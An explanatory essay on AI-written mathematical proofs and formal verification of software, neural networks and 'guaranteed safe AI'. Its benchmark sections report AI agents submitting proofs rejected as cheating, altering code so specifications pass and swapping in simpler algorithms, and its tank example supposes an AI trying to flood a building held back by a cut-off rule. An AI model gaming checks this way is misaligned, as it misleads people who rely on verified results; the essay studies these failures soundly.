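Rubinstein has begun using Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof for the zeta function. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces this bound to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms. The guide doesn't fully prove any of the 13, so a reader can follow much of the outline but still has to rely on Lean for the central step.

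Readers also need to know that an explanation matches the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still correct, but as with the Erdős proof that Aristotle repaired, Lean's check does not verify the text that people read.

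BB(5) may have a mild version of this mismatch. If the Rocq proof for Skelet #17 differs from Xu's, checking it doesn't show that Xu's proof is correct.

### Methods that other people can use

Contributors have used the deciders from the BB(5) proof on six-state machines, and people can adapt them because they understand how the deciders work. By comparison, a certificate for one machine doesn't help with machines that behave differently.

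Anyone can already use the Riemann theorem in another Lean proof, but using its ideas is much harder. Alpöge's theorems cover only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians have similar hypotheses about much broader families of functions. To find out whether the argument extends to those families, a person or an AI needs to know which steps depend on special properties of the Dirichlet case, which a list of accepted theorems doesn't directly show.

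In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that even people who only want answers need understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. They may ask the wrong question and get a correct but useless answer.

Terence Tao worries that an AI solution can also spoil a problem for others. On 3 September, Tao (2026) discussed whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Engineers and weather forecasters don't need the answer, since their methods already work well. The problem was valuable largely because work on it could lead to further progress. Tao feared a mainly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result five days later.

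The concern is partly about incentives. A mathematician who spends years finding a clearer argument may get little credit if someone has already announced an answer. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, declared that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark was harming mathematics. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Timothy Gowers's related fear that the literature could grow enormously without any human community truly understanding it.

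Tao does not object to all AI proofs. On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first because people could read it. A Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was clear but its text still needed work. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least consult its human author.

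There is also evidence that AI results can lead to further advances. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometric problem from 1946. The Decoder reports that a week later, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. They could do this because they understood the technique. In the days after the Riemann proof was released, nobody could yet say they understood the whole proof. Sernau's shorter version and Rubinstein's guide make it easier to study, and Alpöge plans a proper write-up and talks.

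## Do these lessons carry over to safety-critical software and AI systems?

The closed-set argument from the BB(5) proof is also a standard way to prove that software is safe. A program never reaches a bad state if a closed set contains all its starting states and no bad states. In software, such a set is called an inductive invariant.

### A controller for a water tank

Suppose a computer controls the pump that fills a tank 100 cm deep. The tank starts empty with the pump off, and all levels are whole centimetres. Every second, the level rises by 4 cm if the pump is on and falls by 1 cm if it is off, unless the tank is already empty. The computer reads the level at the start of each second and uses that reading to set the pump for the following second, turning it on if the level was below 90 cm and off otherwise.

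We want to prove that the level never exceeds 100 cm. The set of all states with a level of at most 100 cm is not closed, because it contains the state "99 cm, pump on", which leads to 103 cm. The tank never gets into that state, but the proof has to rule it out. A stronger statement works:

*The level is at most 97 cm, and if the pump is on, the level is at most 93 cm.*

| Pump now | Level now | Next level | Pump next |
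|---|---|---|---|
| On | At most 89 | At most 93 | On |
| On | 90 to 93 | At most 97 | Off |
| Off | At most 89 | At most 88 | On |
| Off | 90 to 97 | At most 96 | Off |

Every row ends in a state that satisfies the statement. The empty tank also satisfies it, and an overflowing tank does not, so the tank never overflows.

An AI model could have proposed the numbers 97 and 93, which a small program can check, just as the certificates in Coq-BB5 are checked. If the model had proposed 97 and 95 instead, the check would have failed, because "95 cm, pump on" leads to 99 cm. The model could then use this counterexample to improve its proposal.

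In ordinary programs, many invariants describe loops. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that tests whether a number n is composite by trying to divide it by each number i from 2 to √n, and sets a flag if a division works. One of its invariants is that the flag is unset exactly when no number from 2 to i − 1 divides n. The tool Velvet uses the program and its invariants to derive 15 statements that together imply that the program is correct. Automatic methods prove 14 of them. The last is a fact about numbers, that n is prime if no number from 2 to √n divides it, and a person or an AI prover has to prove it in Lean.

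### What a Turing machine does not have

A five-state Turing machine's table has ten entries, and they determine everything it does. But the rules for the tank are assumptions about a real pump. The proof remains valid for that pump but doesn't cover a stronger one that raises the level by 7 cm per second. With the stronger pump, the same controller will eventually let the level go from 88 to 95 and then to 102 cm.

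Real systems also have users, faulty sensors and attackers. An invariant can allow for different inputs if no possible input takes the system out of the set of states the invariant describes. But someone has to decide which inputs are possible, and an attacker will look for one they left out.

People can also disagree about what to prove. This is hardly a problem for BB(5), whose whole statement takes 121 lines. In *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before verifying it, developers have to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations can interrupt each other. If they choose wrongly, their proof may be useless even though it is valid.

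The formal model may also differ from the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model the code that keeps copies of the Etcd database consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the research paper that introduced the algorithm Etcd uses. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

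### lean-zip, a verified program that crashed

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in 2026 to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified, then asked Claude to find faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

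The first bug was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The header of a 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The parser tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the usual unzip program first checks the listed size against the actual size of the file.

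The second was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime mentioned earlier. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. But 64-bit numbers start again from 0 after 2^64 − 1, so for n = 2^64 − 1 the sum came out as 23. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes but let the program write far more data into them. The April release notes of Lean (2026) report a fix that produces an "out of memory" error instead.

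The theorem about compressing and decompressing is also weaker than it may seem. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, while an attacker can send any file. lean-zip has other theorems, including some about the compression format, but a user has to read them to find out what "verified" means for lean-zip.

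Even so, the verified part held up very well. The post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof. The study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

### Proofs about widely used software

Choosing a modest specification can avoid arguments about what it should say. Many open-source libraries already have fuzz tests, each of which implies the specification that no input should crash the program. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 such libraries.

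According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 MB and rely on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. OpenNET's news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines of Rocq and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

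Working with compiled code removes the risk that an AI model misdescribes the program, since the proof is about the instructions the processor runs. But a proof that a library never crashes doesn't establish that any of its answers are correct.

Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and of post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after a theft. One AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

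Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a *Wired* report that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. The researchers also tested the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. It identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is good evidence that the specifications rule out real flaws, since a specification that was too weak would have let the faulty versions pass.

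The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves. The ratio is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, close to the 313 for Coq-BB5, but a careful reader has more than 200 times as many trusted lines to check as in Coq-BB5. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover only a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal.

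### What AI can do on benchmarks

Benchmarks measure how often AI succeeds on a fixed set of tasks, so they count failures as well as successes. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge et al.) tested models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3 on more than 750 existing programs. The models had to add the annotations, such as invariants, that an automatic verifier needs. The best model succeeded on 68% of the programs.

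Newer benchmarks also ask for the program and its specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, used 1,006 problems from programming competitions. GPT-5.5 got the best result overall, with one attempt at each task:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write a program from a description in English | 97.5% |
| Write a formal specification from the same description | 57.2% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.8% |
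| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

The low rate for proofs is partly due to the lack of feedback. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 produced a valid proof for 14.5% after one round of repairs using the verifier's error messages, and for 48.5% after ten rounds.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents full access to Lean and 43 larger projects, each with several connected files. The best agent, again using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The unproved specifications in a project often depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not found, so more attempts at the separate proofs would not have helped. For the sporadic machines in the BB(5) proof, people also had to find an invariant first.

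In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. This was allowed because the specifications had no speed requirements. The grader also rejected some proofs as cheating, which accounted for 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove.

Results depend heavily on the problems and the tools. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that an open-weight model reached 90.9% on a small set of problems when it could repair its mistakes. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), developing the code and specification together raised the success rate from 5.5% to 44.5% on one set of problems and from 44.3% to 80% on another. More capable models have come out since most of these tests, and the proofs about Signal suggest that the scores from spring 2026 are already a poor guide to what AI can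 prove.

### How often is the specification too weak?

Better provers do not solve the problem of weak specifications, and may make it harder to notice. Feng and colleagues asked for a program that decides whether a list is a sorted list that someone has rotated, such as 4, 1, 2, 3. Their example of a weak specification is "if the program answers 'true', the list is a rotated sorted list". A program that always answers "false" satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes the specification.

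A simple test can detect this before anyone writes a proof. We check whether the specification accepts a wrong answer. For the list 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is "true", but the specification also accepts "false", so it is too weak. With tests of this kind, Feng and colleagues found that about 10% of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks were faulty. Xie and colleagues found 60 that were too weak among their own 1,006 problems, even though experts had reviewed them. One of these, for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

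*Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,936 automatically written specifications that a Java verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the program's result. In another 5.6%, the AI model had changed the code. Counting every accepted proof as a success would have hidden both problems. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which covers 400 problems in four programming languages, also found that checking a program only against the AI's own specification can miss failures.

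*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications on inputs that programming contest competitors had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its 581 specifications passing every test. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8%, but would have reached 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. Nearly a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs in the tests, but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output.

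Misunderstandings of the problems don't fully explain these mistakes, since GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems whose specification it got wrong. It was also unreliable at reviewing specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones that it had written itself. If the same model writes the specification, the program and the review, one misunderstanding can affect all three.

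### Neural networks

Neural network verification is the closest thing in AI to the case-by-case proof of BB(5). Verification tools usually check whether a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some range. For example, a tool may try to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a tiny network that computes

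y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. We want to prove that y is never above 1. Each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate gives only y ≤ 2. This is too coarse because it allows both terms to be 1 at once. If we split the inputs into two cases, the proof is easy. When x is at least 0, y equals x, and otherwise y equals −x, so y is at most 1 in both cases.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases. The networks in ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones and a common test problem, have 300 ReLUs each, which in the worst case gives 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools use estimates to settle large groups of cases at once and split only where an estimate is too coarse. Large language models have billions of parameters, but the harder problem for them may be the specification, since nobody has a formal definition of a harmless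 answer.

It is easier to confirm that a neural network is unsafe than that it is safe, just as it is easier to confirm that a Turing machine halts than that it runs forever. If a network is unsafe, the tool can produce an input that causes the failure, and anyone can run the network on it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a "safe" verdict needs a more complicated proof and checker.

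*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that even verification tools designed to give a definite answer have had bugs and rounding errors that attackers could exploit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, and an error of that size can change a tool's answer about whether a limit holds. The tools themselves are too large and complex to verify directly.

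Researchers are therefore adding certificates. Within each case, the network's behaviour is linear, so the tool has to show that a list of linear inequalities has no solution. In the first case above, a violation would require both x ≤ 1 and 1 < x. Adding the two gives x + 1 < 1 + x, which is impossible. When there are thousands of inequalities, the certificate lists the number to multiply each one by before adding them. Checking it takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the check.

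The neural network verifier Marabou can already produce proofs of safety, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes the first formally verified checker for neural network proofs. The size of these proofs is a serious obstacle, because every case needs its own evidence. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes ways to shorten the proofs after the verifier has found them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving that a simpler network is safe, and that it allows all the behaviour of the original and possibly more. This resembles using a closed set that is larger than the set of configurations a Turing machine visits.

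Even an exact certificate describes a network that computes with exact numbers, but the network in use normally rounds its results. Someone has to show that this rounding cannot push the output over the limit.

### "Guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. A world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the water tank example, these are the rules for the water level, the 100 cm limit, and the check of the four rows.

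The tank example also shows how this could work with an AI system that nobody understands. Suppose the AI decides when to run the pump, but a simple rule turns the pump off after any reading of 90 cm or more. The tank still cannot overflow, because the proof never requires the pump to be on below 90 cm. The proof therefore covers any AI in this position, including one that is trying to flood the building. But the rule would not stop the AI from leaving the tank empty, which the specification does not forbid.

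Critics can object that nobody can write down such rules for an AI that runs a company or gives people advice. Under the proposal's definition, the world model must cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to be a complete model of the world. The proposal also recommends erring on the side of caution where feasible. For the tank, we could allow for any pump that raises the level by up to 7 cm per second. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 87 cm then makes the tank safe again, since a reading of 86 can lead to at most 93 and then 100.

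This reply is convincing for tanks but much less convincing for open-ended tasks. A cautious model of how people might react to an AI's advice would have to allow for nearly anything, including disasters, so the proof would fail even if the AI were harmless. The n-gram method has the same weakness when its description of the tape is too coarse.

AI could also learn the world model from data. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. For example, a model trained on a year of normal operation might predict the tank's level almost perfectly even though its training data included no stuck valves.

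The proposal allows for some of this uncertainty by using several world models or a probability distribution over them. But the overall guarantee can't be much stronger than our confidence that at least one of the models is adequate. If the proof limits the risk to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that all the models omit something important, we can only conclude that the total risk is at most about 1%.

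Writing specifications is similarly difficult. AI models and experts both make mistakes when specifying programming puzzles typically described in about 200 words, so a formal definition of "harm" would probably contain mistakes too. The proposal also allows several specifications, and narrower ones for particular uses. That makes errors easier to find, but each specification guarantees only what it covers.

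The third objection is that nobody can verify a large neural network. One reply is to verify the network's output instead, such as a program, plan or simple safety rule. The proofs about Signal worked this way, since nobody had to verify the AI agents that wrote them. This approach doesn't help with an AI that acts directly in the world, unless something like the pump's cut-off rule can check each action first.

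As of late 2026, the verifier is the most advanced of the three components, at least for software. Research on the world model is at a much earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that future AI agents should learn models that predict well and that a program can analyse formally. It cites early successes, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure, but presents the complete system as a vision.
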